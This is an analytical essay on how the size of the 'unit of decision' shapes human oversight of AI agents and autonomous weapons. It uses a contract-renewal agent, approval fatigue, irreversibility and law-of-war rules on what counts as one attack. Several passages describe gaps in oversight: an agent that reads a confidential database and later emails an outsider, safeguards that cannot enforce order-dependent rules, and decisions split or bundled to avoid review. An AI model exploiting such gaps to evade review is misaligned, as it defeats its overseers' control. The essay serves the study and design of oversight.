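# How choosing the unit of decision moves where human oversight is required

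## What a unit of decision is and where human review can sit

Human oversight is one of the most common safeguards in laws and company policies on artificial intelligence, and it usually requires a person to decide, or at least approve, what an AI system does. This requirement is incomplete until someone specifies how much activity one decision covers. Suppose two firms run the same AI agent, and both state that a human approves what it does. At one firm, an employee approves each of 1,000 steps before the agent takes it. At the other, a director approved the launch last spring, and the agent has not needed approval since. Both statements are true, but the employee and the director decided at different times, knew different things and could stop different things.

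The unit of decision is the stretch of activity that one human judgment is taken to cover. At the first firm it is a single step, and at the second it is everything the agent does after launch.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out through a sequence of actions, with a language model choosing the actions, their order and their number as it works. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that definitions vary, but agents usually have some independence in planning and acting over several steps. An agent preparing a quarterly report may read the customer database, fetch competitors' prices from the web, draw charts and email the result, but it may take a different route on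 a second run. Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. A person who has to approve such work therefore can't sign off on a fixed list of steps in advance.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring the system's operations, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. The definition does not specify how much of the system's activity counts as one decision.

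### Four units, one inside another

An action is one step by an agent that affects something outside it, such as sending an email or running a command. A task is a set of actions that together complete one assignment. A campaign is a set of tasks that the agent pursues over time for one aim. A deployment is the release of a system for a stated kind of use, and it covers all the campaigns and tasks the system then carries out. Each unit contains the smaller ones, so a person who approves a deployment has in some sense approved every action inside it, including actions that nobody has thought of yet.

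A log file shows separate commands, but people have to decide which of them make up one decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm every lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency without asking. Whether the driver is "in the loop" depends on whether the decision in question is the lane change, the route or the braking.

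Recent proposals for governing agents use units of decision of very different sizes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the single tool invocation, meaning any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something. It counts reading a file as well as changing one, so a log would contain more decisions under this definition than under the definition of an action above. Kaptein and colleagues use the whole path that the agent follows on a task. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that adopt agents, ties the deployment decision to everything the agent may do, including actions that run at the same time and the total exposure they create.

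These proposals differ mainly in what they try to catch. A check on every tool call can catch an agent that uses a permission it should not have. But it can easily miss the case that worries Kaptein and colleagues, in which an agent reads a confidential database and later sends an ordinary email to an outsider. The two steps together may leak confidential data, even though each is harmless alone.

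A border drawn where an effect becomes hard to undo is easier to defend than one drawn at midnight or at every hundredth command. But the people who want the agent to run often draw the border themselves. IMDA, for example, sketches a division of labour in which senior managers define the permitted uses and product teams define the agent's design and requirements. This leaves room for splitting an activity so that each part falls below the level that triggers review, and for bundling many decisions so that one approval covers them all.

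### One agent and 40 contracts

A company's agent might renew 40 software contracts in a quarter. For each contract, it takes about 25 actions to get a quote from the vendor, answer counter-offers, cancel unused licences, update the contract register, sign, and schedule the payment. The quarter's work is about 1,000 actions, 40 tasks and one campaign, within a deployment that may run for years. Three years of identical quarters would contain 12 campaigns, 480 tasks and about 12,000 actions.

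The company could place its human decision at any of the four units, and each would bring in a different person.

| Unit | How often someone decides | Likely reviewer | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1,000 times a quarter, or about 15 times each working day | An employee in purchasing | One email, signature or payment, just before it goes out |
| Task | 40 times a quarter, or about three times a week | The manager whose team uses the software | One vendor's final terms beside last year's |
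| Campaign | Once a quarter | The finance director | The list of 40 contracts, the total budget and the negotiating limits |
| Deployment | Once, before launch | Senior executives, with legal and security staff | The agent's purpose, permissions and test results, but no particular contract |

The purchasing employee reads each email but has no reason to add up the bill. The executives decide the agent's purpose and budget before any vendor has made an offer. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the general trade-off: a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value inside one command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Here the wrong value might be an order for 500 licences where the company needs 50. The finance director, who approved a list of vendors and a budget, never sees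 that number. The employee sees it but may miss the error because it is in the 612th request of the quarter.

The unit of decision also affects how easily people can say no. The executives can refuse the agent altogether with little disruption, since nobody outside the company relies on it yet. The employee can withhold a signature, but by then weeks of emails have led the vendor to expect one. The kinds of mistake also depend on the unit. One bad contract may get through as part of a sound programme (averaging), 40 acceptable renewals may add up to an unaffordable bill (accumulation), and an approval may remain in force after the facts behind it have changed (staleness).

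### Before the act, during it and afterwards

Whatever the unit, a person can oversee an agent's decision before, during or after the act. With approval beforehand, the agent does nothing until the person agrees. Under supervision, the agent goes ahead by default while a person watches and can interrupt. In review afterwards, the person examines what the agent has already done.

Baum and Laux compare the approving human to a gate and the supervising human to a switch. The difference is clearest when nobody responds. Suppose the agent has a contract renewal ready and the responsible manager is on holiday. If the company requires approval, the old contract lapses, but if the agent has announced that it will sign at five o'clock unless someone objects, it signs the renewal.

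Supervision needs a working control and enough time to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this control interruptibility, meaning that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Time is harder to provide. The car in Baum and Laux's example brakes faster than its driver could react, so the driver does not really supervise the braking and can only adjust its settings beforehand. In the contract example, a manager has plenty of chances to step in during a three-week negotiation, but only a second to do so during the signature.

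Review after the act can correct the next case more easily than the present one. Baum and Laux classify a review by whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect. A manager who reads finished renewals every Friday therefore still reviews before the act if the agent holds them until then. Reviewing afterwards may be reasonable where the company can undo the agent's work. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles routine IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a cross-section of these cases every two weeks, and the company can correct the errors because every action in the category is reversible.

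Contracts are less suited to later review because they create obligations to someone else, and IMDA lists entering into one among changes that may be hard to reverse. If an agent asks only after an irreversible act, Zhu and Cai call that notification rather than control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies similar reasoning to emails to third parties and financial transactions, but more narrowly. It treats later review as insufficient on its own if the irreversible outcome would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An overpriced software licence would rarely meet that condition, so the reason for earlier review would have to come more from the company's own interests than from this reading of the law.

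The unit and the moment of review are separate choices, and the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify either. The company could approve an agent's deployment in advance, supervise each of the same agent's campaigns as it runs, and audit a sample of its individual actions afterwards.

### Checkpoints and permission in advance

A checkpoint is a point where an agent must stop until a person decides. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) includes pauses for clarification as well as for permission. Some checkpoints are fixed, such as one before every signature. Others depend on what happens. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a pattern in which the agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. IMDA adds unusual behaviour as a trigger, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long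 as the median.

Standing authority is permission that a person gives in advance for a class of future actions. For example, the finance director might allow the agent to renew any contract below $20,000 if the price rises by no more than 5%. The levels of autonomy in *AI-GRACE* show how closely standing authority is tied to the unit of decision. At one level, a human must explicitly approve each consequential external action. At the next, the agent carries out a defined class of such actions within an approved mandate. Both levels require human approval, but each approval covers more at the second level.

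In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) base their account of oversight on this kind of permission. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she reviewed every message, the agent would save her little work, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would miss much of what she cares about, such as confidentiality towards particular people. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then later inspect its records and revise the rules. Software developers already do part of this when they configure an agent and restrict its reach before handing over a task, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) classes as "a priori control".

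Vague permission is a weak form of standing authority. Zhu and Cai observe that an instruction to handle someone's travel sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. They want the permission to specify the resources, the operations, limits on value and time, and the conditions for renewal.

A renewal condition is an event that ends an earlier approval and requires a new human decision. Two cases in IMDA's framework show how it affects the amount of activity one approval covers. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a new authorization that fixes which employee records the agent may use and the maximum bank transfer, so the renewal condition is the end of the month. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, a user's approval to edit files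 lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is permanent for that project or command. Two clicks that feel similar can therefore cover very different amounts of activity. Permanent approvals also have a renewal condition, because the system can require fresh approval when a later command resembles the approved one but looks suspicious.

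Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many things in a row. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) says that users "click approve reflexively" and proposes sorting actions first, with fixed rules that block the dangerous ones and pass the low-risk ones, so that a person reviews only the rest. If an agent handling software contracts sends fifteen requests a day, the load may be bearable. An employee overseeing ten such agents would face 150, which gives the company a motive to choose a larger unit of decision.

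### Why older law is a useful comparison

Lawyers in three fields had to decide what counts as one decision long before AI agents existed. The law of war imposes duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, so it matters whether an attack is one strike or a day of strikes. In medicine, a patient agrees to an operation, not to each incision, and courts have had to decide what happens when the surgeon finds something unexpected. In finance, a client may approve every trade or give a broker discretionary authority, permission to choose trades without asking each time. All three share the features that make the contract agent awkward to oversee: one party authorizes, another carries out the steps, circumstances change in between, and some results are permanent. The comparison is weaker where these laws rely on the person given permission to understand what was meant. A client can ask how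 the broker understood an instruction, and both can draw on a shared professional background. Baum and colleagues point out that human delegation depends on this kind of understanding, which a manager can check in conversation, and that an AI agent offers no reliable equivalent.

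## What theory says changes when the unit grows or shrinks

Suppose the company with 40 software contracts switches from approving each action to approving each quarter's campaign. The human decision then comes earlier and rests more on forecasts than on facts. It often passes to a more senior person, and it sets limits on future actions instead of stopping particular ones. These four changes tend to occur together because approving more activity at once means approving more of it before it happens.

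### From facts to forecasts

An employee who approves a payment can see the invoice, but the finance director who approves the campaign has only last year's prices, a list of vendors and an estimate of what they will ask for. More preparation wouldn't help the director much, because the vendors haven't made their offers yet. It is also unclear what steps the agent will take, so Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest authorizing a limited exploration first and deciding on anything further once the agent has found a workable plan. If the contract agent collected all 40 quotes before the director approved the rest of the campaign, the director would know the opening prices but not the final ones.

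A larger unit often needs a more senior person because it commits more money and more departments. An employee who may release a $15,000 payment usually can't commit 40 budgets. But the approver's seniority doesn't always rise with the size of the unit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that in the coding agents Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the user who approves single commands can also give one permission that covers many later decisions. A junior programmer can therefore enlarge the unit without involving anyone more senior.

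The reviewer's power changes too. The employee can hold back one email, while the director can cap the total and exclude a vendor but can't reject an offer that hasn't arrived yet. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows this change in the roles it gives users. An "approver" may set conditions in advance for when the agent must ask. An "observer", at the highest level of autonomy, can read the activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off switch. Using that switch to stop one bad renewal would also stop the other 39.

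### The first irreversible act

A person can refuse a whole unit only while every action the agent has completed in it can be undone. If action *i* is the first that nobody can undo, a reviewer who wants to keep the power to refuse the whole unit must decide before the agent takes that action.

In the contract example, the first irreversible act might be a counter-offer, sent as the third action on the first contract. A manager who reviews that contract as one task can see at most two of its 25 actions, or 8%, before the counter-offer goes out. If the agent handles the contracts one after another, the finance director, who reviews the whole campaign, can see at most two of 1,000 actions, or 0.2%, before that point. Enlarging the unit adds actions after the counter-offer but none before it for the reviewer to check.

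*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proves a related result about users who change their instructions while an agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes: those that leave the outside world unchanged, those the agent can exactly undo, those it can make up for at a cost (such as cancelling a ticket for a fee), and those that are irreversible. Once the agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, it can't fully satisfy that instruction, however well it plans. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so the hard part is deciding which class an action belongs to.

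Researchers disagree even about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues say the agent can make up for it by sending a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts it as irreversible, because the system that runs the agent can't restore the earlier state on its own. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the party responsible can write it back alone, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A counter-offer fails the last condition as soon as the vendor receives it. The stricter view seems right here, because even after a correction the vendor would still know that the company would pay $18,000.

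An edit that is easy to undo at first can also become much harder to undo within hours, as other people change the same file. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after an agent's edit, they recovered the original text but erased what someone else had added in the meantime.

Zhai and colleagues recommend arranging work so that irreversible steps come late. The contract agent could cancel old licences after the signature, but it can't delay its counter-offers until a manager has approved the final terms, because the counter-offers produce those terms. So the company has to split the unit into two decisions, one on the negotiating limits before the first counter-offer and another on the terms before the signature. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that actions that are harder to repair justify more evidence and independent review beforehand. But evidence is often scarce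 before the action, so a manager may have to permit less.

### What review costs and what it catches

At 30 seconds each, 1,000 action approvals take 8 hours 20 minutes a quarter. Forty task reviews, one per contract, take 6 hours 40 minutes at ten minutes each. The time falls much less than the number of decisions because the 25 approvals for each contract take only 12.5 minutes in total. A manager who needed 15 minutes per contract would spend more time than the employee who approves every step.

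The company could also keep the small unit and require approval only for actions that it may be unable to undo. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, containing 8,761 agent calls, through a rule of this kind. The rule would have required approval for 1,904 calls, or about 22%. At that rate the contract agent would make about 217 requests a quarter, which would take just under two hours to answer. The real figure would probably be higher, because so much of this agent's work is writing to outsiders. A cruder rule, based on whether a call reads or writes, would have required 1,895 approvals, so the finer rule saved no effort. However, the finer rule required approval for all 29 of the attack actions that Waghmare and Sufi could trace, while the cruder rule did so for 18. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

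Time is only half of the comparison, because reviewers also differ in what they catch. The following model is illustrative, and all its rates are assumptions. Suppose two of the quarter's 1,000 actions are likely to be harmful. An employee who reviews every action catches 10% of harmful ones and so stops 0.2 on average. Now suppose that managers instead spend their ten minutes per contract reading the agent's plan before it starts. Half of the harmful actions are visible in the plans, and the managers catch 60% of those:

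2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

Plan review stops three times as many harmful actions in less time. If *v* is the share of harmful actions visible in plans, plan review stops 2 × 0.6 × *v* and action review stops 2 × 0.1, so plan review stops more when *v* is greater than one sixth. This break-even share depends only on the ratio of the two catch rates, because the expected number of harmful actions cancels out. If the employee caught 30% instead of 10% in action review, the break-even share would rise to one half, and the two methods would stop equally many harmful actions in this example. Experiments can replace such guesses with measurements, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of every action with rules that users set beforehand.

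A plan probably won't show that an agent will order 500 licences instead of 50, but it will show a needlessly intrusive method. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that can write a report from approved records on the company's own machines, or can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would approve them all. The reviewer would have to compare the two plans to notice that the report doesn't require the disclosure.

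### Averaging, accumulation and staleness

Averaging can hide a part whose harm exceeds its benefit when a reviewer weighs only the totals. For example, a campaign might have ten parts, each worth 10 to the company. Nine do harm of 4 each, and the tenth does harm of 30. The whole campaign brings 100 in benefit against 66 in harm, so the reviewer approves it. The tenth part would fail alone, at 10 against 30. Dropping it would leave 90 against 36 and raise the net gain from 34 to 54.

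It is an error only if the company can drop the bad part and keep the rest. In *Slices and Lumps*, the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell (2019) studies how outcomes change when people divide things up or put them together. One of her examples is a bridge built from ten segments. It is useless until the last segment is in place, so someone deciding whether to build it should judge it as a whole. Most of the 40 renewals are separable, but a database licence and the licence for a program that needs the database may not be.

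When risks accumulate across actions, a single action is too small a unit. Suppose the company forbids any action with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and each of the 1,000 actions carries a 0.1% chance. Every action passes, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one action causes serious harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the company applied its 1% limit to the whole quarter instead, ten actions would use it up. If a single shared fault caused all the risk, the chance of any harm could be as low as 0.1%, but then all 1,000 actions would go wrong together.

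Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, uses the same structure against moral theories that absolutely forbid an act once the risk of wrongdoing passes a threshold. Two acts can each fall just below the threshold and be permissible, even though doing both is forbidden. In his example of criminal punishment, a court may be sufficiently sure of each defendant's guilt, yet a system that keeps convicting people on that standard is virtually certain to punish some innocent people. A defender of thresholds could apply them to the whole series of acts, but would then have to say where the series ends. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds a similar weakness in rules that ignore improbable states of the world, because the recommended act depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

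Courts often judge the parts of a case separately. *Aggregation and Law* (Porat and Posner, 2012) describes a plaintiff who brings two independent claims. If each is 40% likely to be valid, a court will usually reject both, although there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is valid. Courts also generally refuse to combine two lesser wrongs that would together justify a remedy.

Accumulation doesn't depend on chance. If the finance director lets the agent renew any contract below $20,000, the agent can commit almost $800,000 across 40 contracts without exceeding its authority. Zhou and Zhang give a smaller case, in which a user authorizes an agent to buy one item and the agent delegates the job to two others, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The remedy is a shared count in which each agent reserves part of the allowance before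 it buys. The system must check the remaining allowance and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or both agents could claim the last item.

The longer the delay between approval and action, the more likely the approval is to be out of date. Suppose some fact behind an approval, such as a rival vendor's price, has a 2% chance of changing each week. The chance that the approval is out of date is 2% after one week, 23% after a 13-week quarter and 65% after a year. Approvals of small units are usually less likely to be out of date because the action follows soon after, but a payment approved on Friday can still be wrong by the time it goes out on Monday.

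People also change their minds, and Zhai and colleagues expect this to happen more often during longer tasks. If the agent can undo its steps, a change of mind need not waste much work. They tested a method that goes back only to the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction. Across 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it matched the quality of starting over while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. Withdrawing permission is less effective once the agent has submitted a request to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel the request, so the company may have to ask the vendor whether the order went through.

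### Reviewing at several levels

Since large and small units fail differently, it makes sense to use both. The finance director could cap the quarter's spending to limit what the contracts add up to. A manager could judge each contract separately, so that a bad one isn't approved because the other 39 are good. Just before signature, software could compare the current terms with the approved ones and alert the manager if they differ, which would catch some stale approvals without another routine review. Some products already have checkpoints at more than one level. Devin, a coding agent, has one for its plan and another for the resulting code change.

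Adding full action review to full plan review is expensive, and the benefit depends on whether the two groups of reviewers miss different things. The illustrative model gives these results:

| Arrangement | Review time per quarter | Harmful actions stopped, out of 2 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 8 h 20 min | 0.2 |
| Every contract plan | 6 h 40 min | 0.6 |
| Both, with independent misses | 15 h | 0.74 |
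| Both, if action reviewers catch only what plan reviewers also catch | 15 h | 0.6 |

Even if misses are independent, the additional 8 hours 20 minutes stop only 0.14 more harmful actions. In the last row, they stop none. Sorting actions by risk would save much of this time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places a middle tier between actions that pass freely and those that need approval. In this tier, the agent announces a medium-risk action and leaves perhaps 30 seconds to cancel it.

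Shared blind spots are harder to remove. Kaptein and colleagues examine four common safeguards: instructions to the agent, access permissions, the agent's built-in checks, and content filters. They recommend keeping all four but find that none can enforce a rule that depends on the order of earlier actions. A company could therefore use all four and still miss the database-and-email leak. Adding a person to approve the email helps only if that person can see what the agent read beforehand.

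Information can also disappear between levels. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice. The system converts this permission into a credential that permits sending mail, and the mail service correctly accepts the credential even if the message is addressed to Bob. Human reviewers have the same problem when they all rely on the agent's summary. If that summary omits an automatic-renewal clause, the director, the manager and the employee may all approve the contract. Giving one of them the vendor's original document would probably do more good than adding a fourth reviewer.

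### What the arithmetic leaves out

The detection model treats all harmful actions as equally bad. Suppose instead that the one hidden from the plans is *w* times as serious as the one visible in them. Action review then prevents 0.1 × (1 + *w*) units of harm and plan review prevents 0.6, so action review prevents more once *w* exceeds five. A company that mainly fears a rare and disastrous payment could reasonably prefer action review even though it stops fewer harmful actions.

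The model also holds the catch rates fixed, although an employee may read the tenth request more carefully than the 900th. It assumes that the work stays the same wherever the company puts its checkpoints, but people who want to avoid review may deliberately divide or combine decisions. It also takes the boundaries of each unit as given, and a detection rate can't establish whether 40 renewals are one decision or 40. Fennell notes that the same difficulty arises in law when deciding what counts as a single crime and when that crime begins and ends.

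## Law of war: what counts as one attack

In the law of war, it is also unclear what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, applies many of its limits on the use of force to each "attack". Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", including those in defence. The definition doesn't settle whether an hour of gunfire is one attack or many.

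Under Articles 51 and 57, the people planning an attack or deciding on it must take every feasible step to confirm that the target is a military objective, such as a tank or an ammunition depot. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. They may not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. If it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts similar duties as customary law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and regard it as law.

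In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2023 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bruun, Bo and Goussac point out that each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions. The more uses of force that count as one attack, the less often a person must make that assessment. This rarely matters for a soldier with a rifle, who is present for every shot, but it matters a great deal for an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. Its user may make one decision in the morning, and by evening the weapon may have fired a dozen times at targets the user never saw.

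Some duties apply no matter how attacks are counted. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations, so a commander who treats a day of firing as one attack must still take that care between shots.

### Thirteen shots at eight tanks

The legal researcher Jonathan Kwik argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that uncertainty about the size of an attack is an underrated part of the controversy over autonomous weapons. The Asser Institute (2024), where Kwik works, illustrates the problem with one commander's day. At noon the commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At 15:00 the commander sends the same weapon against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots.

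| What counts as one attack | Attacks that day | When someone must judge again |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 | Before every shot |
| All shots at one target | 8 | Before the weapon turns to another tank |
| Shots close together in time and space (Kwik's test) | 5 | When the weapon moves to a separate place or starts again later |
| Each activation | 2 | At noon and at 15:00 |

Under another reading, all shots at targets that share a characteristic count as one attack. Taken literally, this could make the whole day's shots at tanks a single attack.

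Kwik takes a position between the two ends of this range, in which what counts as one attack depends on closeness in time and space, and the closeness required varies with the circumstances. He rejects treating every shot as an attack because a person would then have to judge before each one, which would rule out autonomous weapons altogether. He also rejects treating each activation as one attack, because a single decision could then cover a great deal of firing that nobody reviews.

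His total of five probably consists of one attack at noon and four in the afternoon. The platoon's tanks were together, so the shots at them count as one attack. The other four tanks were guarding different routes, so each is a separate attack even though the commander activated the weapon only once. On this count, the commander must verify once for the platoon and again for each route. Separate checks make sense because a bus full of civilians may be passing one of the four tanks while the other three roads are empty.

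The protocol forbids one kind of bundling that resembles the afternoon's activation. Under Article 51(5)(a), a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separated military objectives in a city, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. The rule is aimed at area bombing, and a weapon that fires at each tank individually does not destroy the streets between them. But the rule does support Kwik's use of distance, since clearly separated objectives don't become one merely because the same commander wants to destroy them on the same afternoon.

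Any test of closeness also needs a limit on total time and distance. Suppose the weapon fires every five minutes from noon until six, moving 100 metres each time. Each shot is close to the one before it, so a test that compared only neighbouring shots would count all of them as one attack, even though they span six hours and more than seven kilometres.

### Between a shot and an operation

Governments and lawyers disagree widely on what counts as one attack. At a SIPRI meeting of 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022, some argued that "every shot is an attack". In 2019, the United States told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

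The narrow reading is hard to defend even for ordinary guns. Since 1980, warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. It fires dozens of rounds a second at one missile. No one could verify the target again between rounds, and nothing relevant would have changed in that time.

The American position avoids this absurdity, but if neither the activation nor the firing is necessarily an attack, a commander needs another way to tell when one attack has ended and the next has begun. The US statement allows a sensible answer, such as one engagement with one enemy unit, but it also allows a week-long operation to count as a single attack.

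It is just as hard to say when an attack starts. Bruun and colleagues place the earliest plausible moment at the point when the activated weapon begins comparing sensor data with its target profile, a stored description of what to strike. The latest is when the weapon applies force. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, can circle over an area for two and a half hours searching for enemy radars. A judgment made at launch comes shortly before the attack if the attack begins with the search, but may be hours old and out of date if it begins with the strike. Because the law does not define when an attack starts, it is also unclear how current the commander's information has to be.

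### Advantage from the attack "as a whole"

The size of an attack also affects the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the advantage from an attack means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. Germany, Italy, Canada and several other states have made similar declarations.

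This makes sense because the value of one strike can depend on another. If an enemy column can cross a river by either of two bridges, destroying one achieves almost nothing, because the column will use the other, but destroying both stops the advance. A commander who had to justify each strike alone could justify neither. The strikes are like the segments of Fennell's bridge, which are useless until the last one is in place.

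The same reading allows harm and advantage to be averaged across strikes. Suppose the commander adds a third strike, on a depot in a crowded district, which would do little to stop the column and would kill many civilians. The advantage from striking the two bridges could make the package of three look acceptable, even though the commander could drop the depot strike and still stop the column.

The declarations concern military advantage, and a commander must count civilian harm over the same activity. Otherwise the commander would compare the benefit of three strikes with the harm from one. The declarations also do not relax the duty to verify targets. Each bridge must still be a military objective, whatever the operation as a whole achieves.

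In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, gives several reasons for tying verification to particular targets. One comes from the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over attacks on Sarajevo. The appeals judges looked at who the targets were in specific incidents and refused to decide whether attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they occurred. Another reason comes from the protocol's wording, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

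The law of war can therefore use units of different sizes for different duties. A commander verifies each target, weighs advantage over an attack that may include several targets, and takes constant care throughout an operation. Reasons for weighing advantage over a large unit do not justify verifying targets less often.

### Human control over individual attacks

Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, built its best-known proposal on this unit. It called on states to require "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, set out the reasoning in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a paper for a UN expert meeting. (The organisation takes its name from the protocol's provision on reviewing new weapons.)

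Moyes starts from the fact that the law addresses people. A weapon that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is carrying out a process, not applying the law, and a commander should have taken that process into account when assessing the planned attack. The law also requires the commander to aim at a specific military objective and to assess the advantage in the circumstances at the time. Moyes concludes that a machine can't go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a legal judgment on each and has some means of acting on it. He thinks building that judgment into the software beforehand would abandon the case-by-case structure of the rules.

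Moyes accepts that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, but he argues that it needs limits in time, space or purpose. He wants to keep it at the tactical level, where soldiers fight particular engagements, because commanders who judged only the broad strategic plan could approve a large operation that contained many individually unlawful acts. According to a Geneva Academy briefing, people also need limits in time and space to recognise changed circumstances and adjust an operation soon enough.

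Moyes fears that autonomous weapons will expand what counts as one attack. Militaries with weapons that can fight across a wide area for many hours have an incentive to describe all that activity as one attack, which would reduce the number of required judgments without any change to the treaty. He adds that states can't rely on their own legal reviews of new weapons to prevent this. A reviewer asks whether soldiers can use a weapon within the rules on attacks, and the answer is less useful if the weapon has already changed what people mean by an attack.

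Some states argue that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack requires a person to follow events as they happen. Germany replied at the UN talks in 2020 that the duty to take precautions doesn't necessarily require human intervention or constant physical control. It considers it enough for users to have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will behave foreseeably and in line with the law, its orders and their intentions. Germany also accepts that the weapon may deactivate itself where necessary.

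The United States describes human judgment as shared across a chain of command. A commander with authority over the necessary resources may decide whether a precaution is feasible, while a separate unit warns civilians. This accurately describes how armies work, and it weakens the idea that one person decides each attack. But it makes defining what counts as one attack more important, because everyone in the chain needs to know which attack their part belongs to.

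Other lawyers reject the question of how much human control is needed and ask only whether the weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. Sari quotes several scholars who find nothing in Article 57 that requires a person to carry out each step of targeting. One of them, Marco Sassòli, allows planners to be far from the attack in time and distance if they define its parameters and ensure that the weapon has the information it needs to apply them.

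These replies are stronger against Moyes's claim about who must perform each step than against his fear about the unit. A perfectly foreseeable weapon could still strike 50 targets over two days, and a commander weighing civilian harm against military advantage would have to know whether that was one attack. Germany's standard may limit the unit indirectly, because users can rarely have sufficient assurance about what will happen in a town over two days, though they might well have it for an empty stretch of ocean.

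### One judgment for every possible strike

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Since an autonomous weapon strikes without further human intervention, they have to do so before activating it. This approval in advance is demanding because they must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for any relevant change in circumstances that they could reasonably foresee.

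Sari reads this position to mean that each engagement is a separate attack, but that all of them begin at activation. In Kwik's example, this would mean eight attacks but only two moments of decision. The number of attacks can therefore differ from the number of human judgments, which neither side of the dispute over shots and activations makes clear. The ICRC's rule also does not let lawful strikes offset an unlawful one, so it prohibits a launch that would probably produce nine lawful strikes and one unlawful strike, however useful the nine would be.

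No commander could meet this standard for a weapon that roams a town all day looking for vehicles. The ICRC agrees and concludes that states must set strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings, so that only a few outcomes are possible. Most existing autonomous weapons already operate within such limits. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC warns that these limits are loosening as armed forces develop swarms and use AI in targeting.

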